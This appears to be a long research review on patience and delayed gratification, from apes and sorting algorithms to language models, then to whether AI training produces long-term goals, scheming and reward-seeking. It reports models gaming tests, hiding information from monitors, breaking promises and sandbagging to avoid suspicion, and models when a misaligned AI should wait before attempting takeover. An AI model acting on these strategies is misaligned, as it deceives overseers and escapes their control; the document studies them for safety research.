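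Apes and ravens have passed tests in which they choose a tool and use it after a long delay. In one, orangutans and bonobos had to pick a useful tool from four objects, then leave the room for 1 or 14 hours before they could use it to get food. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) simulated this study and a similar one on ravens with a model that learns only by association, and reproduced their main patterns. The tool becomes rewarding in itself because it has led to food in training, just as a click becomes rewarding to a rabbit that has heard clicks before meals.

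Lind's learning equations contain no term for the length of the delay. They link the tool to the apparatus and the apparatus to food, so waiting overnight is no harder for the simulated animal than waiting an hour. Once it has made one good choice, it needs no further effort as time passes. A long delay is therefore weak evidence of sophisticated planning unless the animal has to resist something or revise its choice while it waits.

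### Stopping a movement is a different skill

The largest comparison of self-control in animals, by MacLean and colleagues in 2014, tested 567 animals from 36 species, but it did not involve waiting. *The comparative science of "self-control"* (Beran, 2015) describes the two tasks. In one, an animal learned to find food in one place, then watched the experimenter move it and had to search the new place. In the other, it had to reach around the side of a transparent cylinder for food without first grabbing at it through the wall. Animals with larger brains tended to do better, and absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success.

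Beran disputes that these results reveal how self-control evolved. Both tasks require the animal to suppress a movement that won't work, but neither offers a choice between a small reward now and a larger one later. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* draws the same distinction. Parrots are among the best animals at waiting for better food, but the parrots in that study did much worse on the cylinder task than ravens and other crows had.

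Brain size is also a less reliable guide than the original comparison suggested. That comparison included very few birds, and *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds match great apes despite having much smaller brains. However, *Self-control has a social role in primates*, a 2025 reanalysis of MacLean's data, found that only monkeys and apes did better than chance on the task with the moved food. These results concern which animals can stop a habitual movement. They don't show whether any of the 36 species has foresight or how long it would wait for a reward.

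### Patience and intelligence in people

More intelligent people tend to be more patient in experiments. Noah Shamosh and Jeremy Gray combined 24 studies in *Delay discounting and intelligence* (2008) and found an average correlation of −0.23 between intelligence and how steeply people discounted later rewards. If both traits follow a bell curve, intelligence would account for only about 5% of the variation in patience, and about 43% of people with below-average intelligence would be more patient than average.

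Even a much stronger correlation would not show that patience requires intelligence, because everyone in these studies had human intelligence, and we cannot infer from them what happens far below that level. The correlation may also have other causes. Someone good at arithmetic may notice that a delayed payment offers an excellent rate of interest, while someone short of money may need the smaller sum today. One clear case of waiting without general intelligence is enough to show that waiting does not require it, and Mazur and Logue's pigeons are such a case.

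The best-known evidence linking patience to later success comes from the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or get two by waiting. Early studies at Stanford found that children who waited longer did better at school as teenagers. Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan re-examined this finding with a larger and more varied group in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* (2018). Among children whose mothers had no college degree, each extra minute of waiting at about age four was associated with achievement a tenth of a standard deviation higher at 15. This link was about half as strong as in the original studies, and it shrank by two thirds when Watts and colleagues accounted for family background, early ability and home life. Most of the link came from whether a child could wait even 20 seconds.

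Jessica Sperber, Deborah Vandell and colleagues (2024) followed 702 of the participants to age 26. Waiting time in childhood had a correlation of 0.17 with education and −0.17 with body mass index, but almost none of the links between waiting time and adult outcomes remained after the researchers adjusted for the children's backgrounds.

How long a child waits also depends on whether the child believes the promise. In a 2013 experiment by Celeste Kidd and colleagues, children waited about 12 minutes on average if the experimenter had kept earlier promises, but only about three minutes if the experimenter had broken them. If a child doubts that the second marshmallow will arrive, eating the first one early can be a sensible choice. The same logic makes a discount factor equivalent to a chance of interruption.

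### A sorting procedure that goes backwards

Some programs far simpler than a pigeon appear to delay gratification. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) studied short procedures for putting a list of numbers in order. In their version of one such procedure, bubble sort, each number swaps places with any neighbour that is on the wrong side. They define delayed gratification as temporarily moving further from a goal in order to make gains later. They measure progress by the percentage of numbers in the right order relative to the number before them. To score delayed gratification, they subtract the drop in this percentage during a setback from the rise that follows, then divide the result by the drop.

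To test whether the setbacks served a purpose, the researchers froze some numbers in place, like damaged cells in a body. The average score for bubble sort rose from 0.24 with no frozen numbers to 0.37 with three. The procedure therefore gained more from going backwards when more frozen numbers were in the way, although it had no instructions for dealing with them and never checked its own progress. A second procedure's score rose less, from 1.1 to 1.19, and a third's showed no clear trend.

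But whether bubble sort goes backwards depends on how one measures progress. In the list 2, 4, 1, 3, two of the three neighbouring pairs are in order, and the only possible swap is between 4 and 1. That swap produces 2, 1, 4, 3, which has only one pair in order, so the list seems to have become less sorted. Two more swaps put all three pairs in order. The list lost one ordered pair and then gained two, which gives a delayed gratification score of 1.

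If we count every pair of numbers in the list, not just neighbours, the original list has three pairs in the wrong order, and each swap removes exactly one. By this measure, every swap brings bubble sort closer to its goal, and it never sacrifices progress. It also has no smaller reward to refuse, so it does not delay gratification in the strict sense. It follows a fixed rule and appears patient only because of the measure the observer chose. An observer could make a similar mistake with any system whose goal they have to guess.

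### What language models say about waiting

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between sums of money at different delays, as psychologists ask people to do, and inferred a discount curve from its choices. The choices closely fit a hyperbolic curve, on which a reward loses value quickly at first and then more slowly, as it usually does for people. Rewards in the distant future still kept considerable value on GPT-4o's curve.

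More recent results suggest that some language models' stated preferences are more patient than people's. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard set of 27 choices between less money sooner and more money later. They found that the models' discount rates were three to eight times lower than those of a human comparison group. On a hyperbolic curve, the human rate of about 0.013 a day halves a reward's value after about 77 days. The models' rates were below 0.005 a day, so halving would take more than 200 days.

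These preferences are not very stable. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that asking for written reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied both the delay and the extra money for waiting. Most models' choices did not follow the pattern expected of people, who become more willing to wait as the bonus grows and less willing as the delay grows, so a single discount rate describes these models poorly.

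Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models reason about time or just prefer large, distant sums. They offered models $20,000 in six months or a larger sum, between $100,000 and $500,000, in ten years. Some versions set a deadline between one and five years away, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. In those versions, the small Qwen model they studied most closely chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because its answer depended on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, including Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed when the deadline was further away.

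The Qwen model's patience was clearly separate from its competence. It had a stable preference when there was no deadline, but it could not work out when waiting was pointless. Rios-Sialer and colleagues could adjust this preference directly by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. This made the model sound more patient without teaching it anything about the world, although stronger versions of the pattern made its writing worse.

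All of these results are based on models' answers to hypothetical choices. A model that picks $100 next year over $50 today receives neither and doesn't wait. Its training text contains plenty of financial advice in favour of saving, and probably some of the questionnaires. It may behave quite differently during a task. For example, the models in Payne's tournament never made a concession, though these were not the models in the 2026 discounting studies. A fairer test would let one agent run a simulated business in which it could take profits early or reinvest them, then compare its decisions with its answers to the questionnaire.

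### Which kinds of waiting need general competence?

Patience looks like an achievement in people partly because resisting temptation takes effort. It may also take effort for cuttlefish, which turned away from the prawn while they waited. A program has no impulse like hunger or boredom to overcome unless its design or training makes it prefer early rewards. It can stay idle for a year as easily as for a second. How long a machine waits is therefore almost no guide to its intelligence. It can wait by following a fixed rule or a trained habit, and neither requires general competence.

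Comparing imagined futures requires more, but the necessary knowledge can still be narrow. The Sokoban network that moved in circles while its plan improved had learned only about boxes and walls. General competence becomes necessary when the relevant futures could involve almost anything. A person choosing between saving for a pension and buying a new kitchen, for example, has to consider health, inflation and what the family will need in twenty years.

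The same is true of waiting against an opponent. Within the fixed rules of a game, a narrow system can learn when to hold back, just as Meta's Cicero learned to manage alliances in Diplomacy. Outside a game, the other side can bring in a lawyer, tell a newspaper, or walk away and deal with someone else. To keep waiting sensibly through such changes, a system needs broad knowledge of what people might do, which a discount factor can't provide.

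## Can training on short tasks give a system long-term goals?

A system can be good at long-range planning without having long-term goals. The Go program planned over a whole game with no goal beyond the final move. Outside games, if training rewards an AI system when an engineer approves its fifty-year plan for a railway, the system could learn to draw up excellent plans without caring whether anyone builds the railway.

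A system has a reason to hold back now for the sake of a later episode only if its goal extends beyond the current one. Suppose it can score 10 today by cheating, or score 8 honestly and earn trust that it could exploit next year. If its goal covers only today's score, it will cheat, however well it can predict what would happen next year.

A high discount factor makes training patient only within an episode. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) reports that developers who train language models on verifiable tasks typically set the discount factor to 1 and give a single reward at the end. The first action of a very long episode then gets full credit for the final reward, but no credit for anything that happens in the next episode.

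It is also hard to say what a system's goal is. Barak and Edelman propose that an agent has a goal if the simplest explanation of its past actions is that it was trying to achieve that goal. This definition works well for a chess program but badly for a system that behaves well for now in order to do something else later, because the simplest explanation of its actions so far would be that its goal was to behave well.

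### Why short tasks might produce only short-term goals

Barak and Edelman argue that short-term training would consistently produce a long-term goal only if pursuing that goal correlated with doing well on the training objective. Their example is an AI programmer that is rewarded during training when its code passes a set of tests. After training, it is also asked to write the tests for its own future work. The worry is that it could write one faulty test, accepting a low reward for that task in order to collect easy rewards on later ones. They consider this worry unfounded because training maximised the reward for each task separately, not the total over a series of tasks that the system could influence.

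Suppose the programmer normally earns 0.6 points per task. By sabotaging one task and scoring 0, it could earn 1 point on each of the next ten, for a total of 10 points over the eleven tasks instead of 6.6. If training scores each task separately, the algorithm compares the 0 with the usual 0.6 and makes the sabotage less likely. The points from the next ten tasks reinforce only what the system did on those tasks.

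They also give an example from GPT-3, which learned to predict the next word of human writing. Once the word "blah" has appeared about ten times in a row, another "blah" is very predictable. A model trained to make its whole output predictable might therefore write a few unlikely words and then repeat "blah" forever. GPT-3 doesn't do this, but it learned from human text, so its training gave it no opportunity to learn this strategy. RL does score text that the model wrote itself, and a model rewarded for total predictability could well learn to repeat "blah". The example is good evidence that it matters where training stops adding up rewards, but weaker evidence about what RL does to language models.

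In a footnote, Barak and Edelman concede that training on short episodes could produce a long-term goal by accident. They expect this problem to be easier to avoid than that of choosing a safe goal for a system designed to care about the long term. They mainly dispute the claim that every powerful system would end up with long-term goals, and a few accidents would not establish that claim.

Another argument against long-term goals is based on how training changes a network. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, makes many tiny adjustments to a network's parameters, each in a direction that should improve its current results. Suppose a system would score better if it had a long-term goal and played along with training to protect that goal. Gradient descent could lead the system there only if each small extension of its goal slightly improved its score.

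Training on short tasks seems unlikely to give a system long-term goals if training will continue for another three months. A goal that extends a day, two days or a week past the episode gives the system no reason to cooperate with training, because it will still be in training when that time is over. The longer goal may also distract the system from its task and lower its score, so training would tend to shorten the goal again.

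A system also needs situational awareness, meaning that it knows it is an AI in training and roughly how training could change it. To play along in training to protect a long-term goal, the system needs both the goal and this knowledge, so if it has neither, a small increase in one alone gains nothing. This part of the argument is weaker now, because models can acquire situational awareness for other reasons. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies on the growing situational awareness of frontier models.

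Pretraining may also help, because it gives a language model a good grasp of what following instructions means before RL gives it much of a goal. RL may then have to change the model less to make it aim to follow instructions than to build a separate goal and the reasoning needed to hide it.

### How a longer goal could still arise

The main reply is that a capable system with a long-term goal has a reason to score well, whatever the goal is. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a system that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run. If competent, it will do whatever keeps it in use, because that leads to more paperclips. A system that wants only today's paperclips would neglect its work, and training would correct it.

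This satisfies Barak and Edelman's condition in an unexpected way. The goal correlates with high reward because the system has worked out that it should earn high reward. That reasoning takes very little long-range skill. A system could conclude that it must do well today to avoid being changed, yet be much worse than people at planning a business.

But the paperclip system has to work out in every episode what would score well, while a system that simply wants to do the task can learn this from thousands of rewarded attempts. The extra reasoning may lower the paperclip system's score. *Scheming AIs* gives about a 25% chance that a somewhat better-than-human system would perform well in training largely to gain power. That estimate assumes the system has coherent goals and situational awareness, and that developers trained it by standard methods on long, real-world tasks. *Scheming AIs* suggests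 shorter training tasks as a fairly simple way to reduce the risk.

In *Two sources of beyond-episode goals*, a section of that report, Carlsmith describes three ways a system could acquire a goal that extends beyond the training episode. In the first, a system that learns to collect gold coins comes to want coins in general before it knows that episodes exist. If it never has to choose between coins now and coins later, training equally rewards wanting coins in this episode and wanting them over all time. Once the system understands training, it does what training rewards in order to protect its goal. In the second, an AI scientist that already understands training develops a broad curiosity about the universe through its work. In the third, training extends the time horizon of an existing goal because a longer-term goal would give the system a reason to do what training rewards.

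The argument about small steps applies mainly to the third route. In the first two, the goal arises for other reasons and only later leads the system to cooperate with training. Carlsmith compares the third route to turning a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the distant future by slightly adjusting his brain. But he doesn't rule out this route, since people have also wrongly assumed that eyes could not evolve through small improvements.

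Those two routes are more plausible if goals have no time limit by default. A system that gets five minutes for each maths problem might learn to want the problem solved, regardless of when. *Non-myopia stories*, a collection of arguments about why an AI might care about more than its current episode, points out that collecting stamps indefinitely is a simpler goal than collecting them until 11:59 tonight. But a goal that is short in English may not be simple for a network to represent. Some goals also aren't about future outcomes. For example, a model might care that its answer is honest without caring about the answer's consequences.

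Training also penalises a long-term goal whenever it leads to a lower score. In Carlsmith's example, the maths system spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem sometime in the next century. Developers can set up similar choices, such as offering the coin collector more coins later in exchange for fewer now, and penalise it for accepting. This works best before the system understands training. Afterwards, it might protect its goal by refusing the offer.

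Carlsmith is also unsure how a system would measure time. He defines an episode by calendar time, but the system may keep track of tokens, clicks or simulated steps. An assistant that learns to finish its work within 100 clicks might take a few minutes in training. If it later makes one click a day, the same limit allows it more than three months. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because a limit on clicks doesn't confine a goal to any particular period.

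A system might instead start with a messy set of habits and impulses, then settle on an explicit goal when it reflects on them. Some people have adopted very long-term goals this way. Carlsmith is wary of the comparison because many reflective people still choose short-term goals, and because AI safety researchers who care about the distant future may be too quick to expect that AI systems will too.

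Selection between systems could also favour long-term goals. In an example from *Non-myopia stories*, 100 stamp-collecting systems train in parallel, and each is rewarded daily for that day's stamps. Every 50 days, the developers replace the worst 50 with copies of the best 50. The daily training takes no account of tomorrow's stamps, but the copying favours systems that gave up a few stamps to get more later. David Krueger and colleagues found that adding this kind of selection sometimes made systems act for the benefit of later episodes. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, sometimes had the same effect without it. Calling a period an episode therefore doesn't guarantee that training ignores what happens after it.

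Developers create a weak outer loop when they choose between training runs. Picking the best of 16 runs provides only four bits of information, since 2⁴ = 16. This selection might favour an existing tendency, but it could hardly build an elaborate goal from nothing.

### When developers lengthen the episode

Developers may also have good reasons to make systems care about later results. If an AI coding system learns to write code that passes review but breaks a month later, the obvious remedy is to grade the code after a month. If it learns to write code that breaks after two months, developers can wait longer before grading. Each delay solves a real problem but also gives the system a reason to care about a more distant outcome.

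To train a system on long-term results without slowing training down, developers can give a provisional reward immediately and revise it as they learn more, much as people think worse of a decision when its harms emerge months later. An hour-long task could then belong to an episode that lasts for months, because its consequences could still change the system throughout that time. A system trained this way might develop goals that extend months ahead even if every task took less than a day. However, many other things will have affected the result by then, so the late reward will be a noisy measure of the system's own contribution.

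A grader can also base rewards on estimated future consequences without waiting for them, a point *Non-myopia stories* repeats from Ngo. Suppose a human judge scores each feature a system adds to a program by guessing how many users it will attract. To score well, the system may learn to make the same forecast and use it to choose features. Every episode is short, yet the system chooses its actions by their expected effects on the company's growth. Its goal might be to gain more users or only to get a high score from the judge, and these goals would look the same until it found a way to achieve one without the other.

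### Systems that want to score well

A system could be misaligned without a long-term goal. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes systems that aim to have their behaviour reinforced or to be selected for use. Reward-seekers are the best-known example. The table compares idealised versions of these systems with a schemer, but real systems would probably have mixed motives.

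| System | What it aims for | Would it take a large reward now if developers would then replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | High reward on the current episode | Yes |
| Return-on-the-action seeker | High return on its current action alone | Yes |
| Influence-seeker | Being the system that developers put to use | No |
| Schemer | Power to serve its own later aims | No |

Redwood Research gives a reason training might produce one of the first three instead of a schemer. A schemer needs to remember that high reward is only a means and check whether pursuing it is still worthwhile. If the answer is always yes during training, this extra reasoning never affects the system's behaviour and may gradually disappear, leaving a system that pursues reward or selection for its own sake.

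With a single reward R at the end and no discounting, every action has the same return, Gₜ = R. A system that cares only about its current action therefore behaves just like a reward-seeker in ordinary use. It may still be safer, because seizing control through a single action would be almost impossible, and a plan spread over several actions would require each one to help later ones. Redwood Research doesn't find this very reassuring, because an action that gained control of the rewards could easily reward the earlier actions that had helped.

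A reward-seeker's patience depends on how long it believes its episode will last. If it expects its grade in an hour, it has little time to prepare anything ambitious. If it believes that a whole year of use counts as one episode, it might spend months earning trust before seizing control of its reward, even if it cares about nothing after the final grade. Long-term deception could therefore come from a long episode, or from a mistaken belief that a short episode is long, as well as from a goal that extends beyond the episode.

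Developers might catch a reward-seeker by honestly offering it control of its own reward in a sealed environment. It should accept, even if it knows they will retrain it afterwards. But it may not believe the offer, and training it to refuse could teach it to distrust such offers instead of removing its desire for reward. That training could also favour influence-seekers, which would refuse the offer to stay in use.

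Short-term motives may not last once a system is in use. Redwood Research suggests that a slight long-term motive could come to dominate when a system reflects on its goals, because a system that wants reward today has no reason to preserve that desire for tomorrow. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that an ambitious goal might need to arise only once, perhaps by chance or from an unusually ambitious task, to spread between copies through shared memory or further training. Both suggestions are speculative, but if either is right, keeping training tasks short would not determine a system's later goals.

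### Foresight without a long-term incentive

Developers still want systems that can plan. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to train foresight without rewarding a system for setting up its own later successes. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary RL reinforces an action according to its own reward and all the rewards that follow. MONA reinforces it according to

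r + a

where r is the immediate reward and a is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer must give this approval without seeing what the action leads to. The system can therefore learn steps that the overseer finds promising, but training doesn't reward it for a scheme that the overseer failed to foresee.

One of the MONA experiments closely resembles Barak and Edelman's programmer example. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and earned a reward if they were correct. It then wrote the program and earned another reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model wrote better programs, though its measured reward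 was lower.

Here both steps belonged to one episode, so ordinary RL credited the test-writing with the easy points that followed. Barak and Edelman could dismiss the worry about rigged tests only because they assumed that training would score each task separately. A developer who adds up rewards across a series of tasks, perhaps to encourage better planning, could create the incentive they dismissed.

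In another experiment, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then used only the summary to decide who got a loan. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary RL, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed this. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

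The last experiment used a simple grid world in which the system earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. With a long enough planning horizon, the system learned to block the camera and push in a second box. With MONA, it pushed in one box as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, the system needed a longer horizon to perform well, but they still found one that worked without leading it to cheat.

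MONA's benefits disappeared when approval depended on results. In a variation of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary. The model again hid nationality in the tone of its summaries, because that helped the copy make profitable decisions. This result rules out many of the easiest ways to automate approval.

Like asking experts to judge plans in advance, MONA sacrifices strategies that are good but hard to understand. AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that just lists the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems, which they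 think developers can still monitor in other ways. Their language-model tests had only two steps, so MONA's value on long tasks is largely unknown.

MONA removes an incentive, but it doesn't determine which goals the system learns. An overseer who approves actions for their long-term benefits, like the judge who forecasts user numbers, may teach the system to aim for those benefits. But the system's plans would at least have to make sense to the overseer during training.

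### What happens when a model's beliefs about its grader change?

A model whose goal is to please its grader behaves just like one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed models' beliefs by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that favoured one kind of behaviour and another authority, such as OpenAI's leaders, that favoured the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then measured how far each copy followed the grader's preferences.

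They applied this method to four snapshots from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Most of the invented preferences concerned trivial points of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots favored the grader more strongly over users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law. The model's choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so it had not simply become more responsive to authority.

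Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
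| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot was much more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. Testing it only under a grader that rewarded honesty would have given a very misleading impression. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

Learning to cheat seems to strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research supplied versions of two models that had learned during RL to pass programming tests by editing them. On one question of programming style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

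These results come from one o3 training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers had to revise their documents and training method extensively to get reliable results, and models sometimes failed to recall the invented facts during a task. The method generally worked when tested on models with known loyalties, but a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks. Comparisons between snapshots are more trustworthy than any single score, because every snapshot learned from the same documents.

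The experiments also cannot distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it to gain something later, because both would follow the grader. The results are good evidence that RL can make a model care more about its grade, but they don't show whether it also has a longer-term goal.

Other signs of restraint are just as ambiguous. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on a Claude Mythos model that gained access to the correct answers without permission. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A schemer might do this to avoid attention, but so would a model that cared only about its current grade, if it expected someone to check the work and cancel the grade.

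Reading models' written reasoning is unlikely to settle the question, because a model may think about its grader without writing it down. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs that it was aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

A more informative experiment would change what a model believes its grade will lead to. Researchers could teach one copy that graders decide which models stay in use for years, and another that grades have no effect after the task ends. A model that seeks only reward should work equally hard for the grade in both cases, while a model with longer-term aims should work less hard for it in the second. But a capable model might recognise that the beliefs were planted, and a model with something to hide would have the most reason to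 act as if it hadn't noticed.

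## When would waiting serve a misaligned system, and what must it know to choose the moment?

A misaligned system with long-term goals may start out too weak to achieve them against people's wishes. Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that such a system might wait. It does not age, so it could spend decades making itself useful in power grids, telecommunications, banks, hospitals and supply chains. It could also influence policy and the allocation of resources in its favour. By the time it acted openly, people would depend on it too much to resist.

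The early part of this plan would be very hard to spot, because a hostile system that runs a power grid well looks just like a loyal one. But the plan works only if the system is a schemer, in the sense used in *Scheming AIs*, and keeps the same goals for decades. The system must also stay in use, since a stored copy of its parameters may last indefinitely but gains no influence, and the plan fails if a rival acts first.

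### Why waiting is risky

An AI system under development can't expect its goals to stay roughly the same, as a person planning for retirement can, because its developers keep training it. If it already behaves perfectly in training, its hidden goal has no effect on its score. Training then neither favors nor penalizes the goal, which may change as a side effect of other adjustments. The system might learn to steer its training to protect the goal, but that seems very difficult, and it might be able to attempt a takeover before it learned how.

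Developers also replace their systems. Claude Opus 4.5 had a successor after three months. If a successor has different goals, replacement may be as bad for the older system's goals as defeat by people.

A system in this position might therefore act early despite the risk of failure. The first to make a serious attempt could be well below human level in many respects and far less capable than the superintelligence Yampolskiy imagines.

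### The best time to act

A small model shows how these pressures trade off. Let the system's chance of success, if it acts after t years, be 1 − e^(−kt), where k sets how fast its chances improve. With k = 0.5, the chance is 39% after one year, 63% after two and 92% after five. Let the system lose its goals or its place at a rate of r per year, so that the chance of still having both after t years is e^(−rt). Its overall chance of success is then:

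e^(−rt) × (1 − e^(−kt))

This is highest when the system waits for

t = (1/k) ln(1 + k/r)

years. Before that point, its chances improve faster, in proportion, than the danger of losing everything eats into them. Afterwards they improve more slowly. The table keeps k at 0.5 and varies the loss rate.

| Loss rate per year | Best wait | Chance of success when it acts | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
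| 0.01 | 7.9 years | 98% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 years | 83% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 5 months | 20% | 8% |

In the last row, the system expects to be replaced after six months on average, which is close to the recent gap between releases.

None of these waits is close to decades long. In this model the best wait is always shorter than 1/r, the average time until the system loses its goals or its place, so a 30-year wait can be best only if that average is more than 30 years. The system's chances must also improve slowly. With k = 0.5 they pass 99% within ten years, so waiting longer adds little. A wait of about 30 years is best if, for example, k is 0.05 and r is 0.014, which gives an overall chance of about 51%.

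Assuming a constant loss rate is somewhat unfair to Yampolskiy, however. If people come to depend on a system, they may find it harder to retrain or replace, so the loss rate would fall over time. That would make a long wait more worthwhile for a system that had survived its first few years, but it would still face the higher loss rate during those years.

The model also assumes that the system starts with no chance of success, so some waiting always helps. Suppose instead that it starts with a 20% chance and r is 0.1. The best wait is 3.1 years if k is 0.5 and 4.7 years if k is 0.1, but if k is only 0.02 the system should act at once, because its chances improve too slowly to justify the risk of waiting. Nick Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds the same pattern when it considers how long people should delay launching superintelligence while safety research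 makes it less dangerous and people go on dying of other causes. If the initial risk of catastrophe is 20%, people in his basic model should launch immediately if the risk falls by 1% a year, wait 2.6 years if it falls by 50%, and wait less than ten months if it falls by 99%.

A misaligned system gains nothing by waiting if its odds never improve. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) studies an AI that earns a steady reward but faces a fixed chance of shutdown at every step. It can seize control, which always works but carries a one-off penalty. Its best policy is to seize control immediately or never. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, remaining under human control is worth about 50 steps' reward and seizing control is worth 99 minus the penalty, so the AI should seize control if the penalty is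 below about 49. With a discount factor of 0.9, it should not seize control even with no penalty, because it would give up one step's reward and it discounts later rewards too heavily for the added security to make up the loss.

### Rivals, successors and the cost of failure

Rivals usually make waiting worse. For example, a system's chance of defeating people might start at 1% and double every year while the number of competing systems triples. If each system is equally likely to win, its chance of beating everyone falls by a third each year, so its best time to act is at the start, when that chance is 1%. A system whose power grows slowly therefore has more reason to act early than one whose power grows fast.

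The prospect of being replaced can also favor a longer wait. In the comments on his post *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, Evan Hubinger argues that a deceptive system has less to lose from replacement if its successor is likely to be deceptive too, with similar goals. If 80% of losses in the model are replacements by such a successor, the effective loss rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the best wait rises from 1.4 years to 3.6. Hubinger adds that systems with the same goals could all wait and then act at the same time. Another commenter replies that people are also built alike and still fail to coordinate, and that even identical systems can have different goals if each cares about its own fate.

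Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* also doubts that successive systems would share goals. If many goals are compatible with good performance in training, two misaligned systems may well end up with different ones. Developers could make different goals more likely by changing the training data between generations. If each system cares mainly about itself, the earlier one would gain nothing from its successor.

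The model gives failure the same value as never trying, which is also unrealistic. People would probably shut down a system that tried and failed, so it would lose whatever it could have gained by behaving well. If loyal service were worth 30% as much to it as victory, the 25% gamble in the table would be a mistake.

### Knowing whether one would win

Even this simple formula requires a system to know how fast its chances are improving, how soon it is likely to lose its goals or its place, and how likely it is to win today. A commenter on Hubinger's post separates three abilities: taking over, deceiving people, and knowing whether one is currently able to take over. If a system gains the last two before the first, it will know that it is too weak and will be able to hide its intentions until it is strong enough. The first attempt that people see may then succeed, even if all three abilities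 improve gradually.

If the third ability arrives late, the system will either act too early or wait too long. The next table, again using k = 0.5, compares the best possible timing with that of an overconfident system, which acts when its real chance is only 22%, and an overcautious one, which waits for a 99% chance.

| System | When it acts | Overall chance, r = 0.1 | Overall chance, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
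| Overconfident | After 6 months | 21% | 17% |
| Best timing | After 3.6 or 1.4 years | 58% | 25% |
| Overcautious | After 9.2 years | 39% | 1% |

Overconfidence is the worse error when the loss rate is low. When the rate is high, a system gives up fairly little by acting too early, but an overcautious one will almost certainly lose its goals or its place before it acts. A system that required a 99% chance of success would wait forever if it never believed its chances had reached that level.

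The 22% figure comes from a real case of overconfidence, though in programming. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave coding agents 100 difficult software tasks and asked a second copy of the same model to review each solution and estimate the chance it was correct. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77%, but only 22% of its solutions worked. The average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which succeeded on 35% of tasks, and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded on 27%.

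As it worked, Claude made a different error and became too pessimistic. Its average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its real success rate. Its confidence fell about as much on tasks it went on to solve as on tasks it failed. An agent that dropped a plan whenever its confidence fell like this would abandon good plans along with bad ones.

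Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether such errors lead to bad decisions. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, and chose the tasks so that a model could do about half of them. Every model overestimated its chances, but its choices were roughly rational given those estimates, so the losses came mainly from the models misjudging themselves. Experience helped some of them. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing.

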